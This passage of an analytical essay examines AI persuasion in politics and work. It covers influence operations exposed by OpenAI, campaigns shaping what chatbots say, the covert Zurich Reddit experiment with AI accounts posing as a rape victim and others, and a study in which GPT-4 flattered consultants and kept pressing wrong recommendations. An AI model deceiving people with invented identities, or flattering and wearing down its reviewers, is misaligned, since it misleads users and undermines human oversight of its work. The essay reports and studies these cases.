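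Simon's point about attention is strong, and the cost study supports it. His point about settled views fits the experiments less well. In the British policy experiments, people who initially disagreed changed their views more than the average participant. Settled views do seem harder to change when they are tied to a party or a famous candidate, as in the American election experiment, and most changes of mind about policy fade within months. His claim is therefore more convincing about lasting changes than about immediate ones.

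Tadepalli's comparison of November 2026 is an early test of this prediction. It found little sign, in the American midterms or in exposed influence operations, of the persuasive skill that models show in the laboratory. This is good evidence against the view that a persuasive model would transform the first election it was used in. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because an election result does not show why people voted as they did.

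Suppose that 20,000 people talk to a campaign's chatbot in a race with a million voters, and that one in 20 of them switches from the opponent to the campaign's candidate. The campaign gains 1,000 votes, which adds 0.1 percentage points to its share. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and could not detect this. But the switch would change the result if the campaign was otherwise going to lose by fewer than 2,000 votes. To measure such an effect, researchers would have to give the chatbot to randomly chosen voters and compare their later choices with those of the rest.

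### What the exposed operations did

OpenAI publishes reports on people who misuse its models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) announced that the company had banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, for operations aimed at American debates about AI. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, which is based in Israel and calls itself an "expert community".

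OpenAI has often found little effect when it has assessed such operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes one that falsely claimed that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. Most of its posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI categorized it as activity confined to one platform with no sign of spreading. Other posts did attract attention, but according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), AI-generated content did not seem decisive. The popularity of the accounts that posted it mattered more. In a scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait", targeted social media advertisements seem to have brought in much of the audience. Both findings fit the cost study, since the operators' success depended on reaching people.

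The operators also used the models mainly to save work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The same operators asked ChatGPT to tidy lists of usernames, polish their reports on their own work, and write code to automate logins.

This limits what we can learn from the failures about persuasive ability. The largest effects in experiments came from conversations in which a model answered one person's objections for several minutes. Posting comments to strangers under an invented persona is much closer to ordinary propaganda, and a stronger model may add little to it. The failures are good evidence that cheaply produced text does not attract an audience by itself, but we cannot infer much from them about how a long conversation with a persuasive model affects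 someone.

### Campaigning for the chatbot's attention

Some campaigns have begun trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. Shortly before the midterms, Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) described CampSight, which the liberal-leaning organisation Run for Something built to help candidates track what chatbots tell people about them. A candidate for the board of a transport district in the Denver area found that chatbots did not recognise his race. Chatbots sometimes tell voters that offices like his don't exist. He put profiles of himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that the site would list the race.

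Everyone gained from that, including the voters, but the same method could be used to benefit only one side. Tim Chambers of the consultancy Dewey Digital told Marketplace that candidates need to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that AI companies use as training data. A candidate who shapes those sources could reach voters through a chatbot they trust without paying for the conversations. The voters would not know that a campaign was involved.

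Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. His team builds the tool, so he has a reason to think so. Nobody in the report measured whether better answers changed any votes, but it does show that campaigns are looking for a way around the problem of reach. The midterms are also a less conclusive test as a result, because such influence would leave no bot accounts to expose.

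### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of reach differently, by going to people who had asked for arguments. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters who change their minds award a symbol called a delta to whoever persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used semi-automated accounts to reply to 1,061 posts with AI-written comments, without telling anyone on the forum.

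*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes how models drafted 16 replies to each post and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. Some replies used only the post itself. Others also used the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from her earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

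| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Human users | 2.7% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Models with the post only | 16.8% |
| Models with guessed personal details | 18.0% |

The comparison with people favors the models, because human comments on the forum include hasty ones, while every AI comment had been selected over 15 others. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the models with individual users. The models given personal details had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's experts, meaning active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. But the AI accounts also claimed experiences that no model has had, which may have won some of the deltas.

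The researchers also discarded posts that their writers later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts. If unconvinced posters deleted their posts more often, the success rates are too high. Awarding a delta is also a way to thank someone publicly, and the researchers did not check what posters believed a month later.

In line with the laboratory evidence, personal details made almost no difference, and training a model to imitate successful comments did not help. The experiment suggests that models can change the minds of people who are unpaid and do not know they are being studied, or at least win their acknowledgement. But these people had invited disagreement, so the experiment does not show that a model could persuade someone who had not.

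The work had not appeared in a journal when the controversy broke in April 2025. The university told the forum's moderators that it could not block publication, and that blocking it would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings. A spokesperson then said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The short summary leaves out much of what other researchers would need to check the results.

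### Why people objected to the method

The objections to the experiment would apply even if every figure were correct. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules forbade AI-generated comments. Accounts in the experiment posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' post, which Retraction Watch covered in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

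The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it considered the risks minimal.

Their argument has some merit, since people may behave differently when they know that a machine is talking to them, but it does not explain the false identities. Someone who changes her mind about sexual violence because a survivor has described it to her is relying on testimony, and here there was no survivor. Deceiving her in this way is harmful whatever she ends up believing. In Retraction Watch's report, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, pointed to a further harm. The forum works only if its users trust that they are arguing with people, and they may now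 doubt it. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on users who had not consented.

### A model that argued back

The Zurich researchers set out to change minds, but in a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, nobody asked the model to persuade anyone. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes how the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The study's researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the model's replies.

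Many consultants questioned the model's answers, as companies tell employees to do with AI. The model often defended its recommendation, even when it was wrong. It first added statistics that supported its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered her and assured her that it had been thorough, but kept the conclusion. Under further questioning it used a wider range of appeals, presenting itself as a reliable analyst and describing the work as something "we" were doing.

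This matters because companies often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says the person checking may be persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the answer. In the second case, she accepts it without changing her mind. A company that looked only at the final recommendation could not tell which had happened.

The study is better evidence of what the model wrote than of how it affected the consultants. Walsh doesn't compare them with consultants whose model conceded or set out the case against its own answer, so we can't say how many recommendations the extra pressure changed. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers have since changed how their models respond to criticism. Describing the replies as salesmanship may also imply too much intention, since a model that has learned to give confident and agreeable answers could produce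 the same replies without anything like a wish to win.

Still, the study shows a kind of influence that reports on propaganda would miss. The consultants sought out the model, gave it close attention and had a decision to make, so the early steps between being able to persuade and actually influencing someone were already complete. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate model criticise the first one's work. Either would give the user a competing view, which she does not get by questioning the same model again.

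### Would anyone notice?

Tadepalli's argument depends on whether effective persuasion would have come to light, and on Reddit it did not. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, the accounts posted AI-written comments on a closely moderated forum for four months, and users never said they suspected AI had written them. The researchers had always planned to reveal the experiment, which a covert operator would not do.

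OpenAI can find operations that use its own services, but it has no account to ban when someone runs an openly available model on a private computer. Clumsy operators are also easier to catch than careful ones, so the exposed operations may be less effective than average. But a very large operation would be hard to hide, because changing millions of votes requires reaching millions of people, and some of them will save the messages, complain or talk to a journalist.

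A simple calculation shows how much to infer when nobody reports a successful operation. Suppose you think there is an even chance that one exists, and let d be the chance that someone would have noticed it by now. If nobody has, the chance that it exists falls to:

(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

| Chance that someone would have noticed (d) | Chance that it exists if nobody has |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
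| 10% | 47% |

For a mass campaign that moved a national election by several points, d is probably high, so the lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that one has happened. For a few hundred false identities on a forum, d may be close to the value in the bottom row, so we can infer almost nothing from the lack of evidence.

Private conversations are even harder to observe. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her burnout, her poor sleep and the cost of her divorce. When the short-staffed hospital offers extra shifts at reduced pay, she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot can use what she has told it to choose an argument that would work on her, and no journalist or regulator will see its answer. She may not suspect anything either, because accepting the shifts could look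 like her own sensible decision.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes worried more about long relationships with chatbots than about short contacts. The effects of these relationships would also be hard to detect. A gradual change of outlook over a year would not appear in a report on influence operations, and a person's friends might attribute it to age or a new job.

Even if researchers saw such a change, they could not easily tell what had caused it. People who confide in a chatbot every evening differ from those who don't, and may have been lonelier or more discontented to begin with. The companies that run chatbots are in a much better position to find out, because they hold the conversations and could run an experiment that outsiders cannot. With users' consent, they could give randomly chosen users slightly different versions of a model and ask all of them the same questions months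 later.
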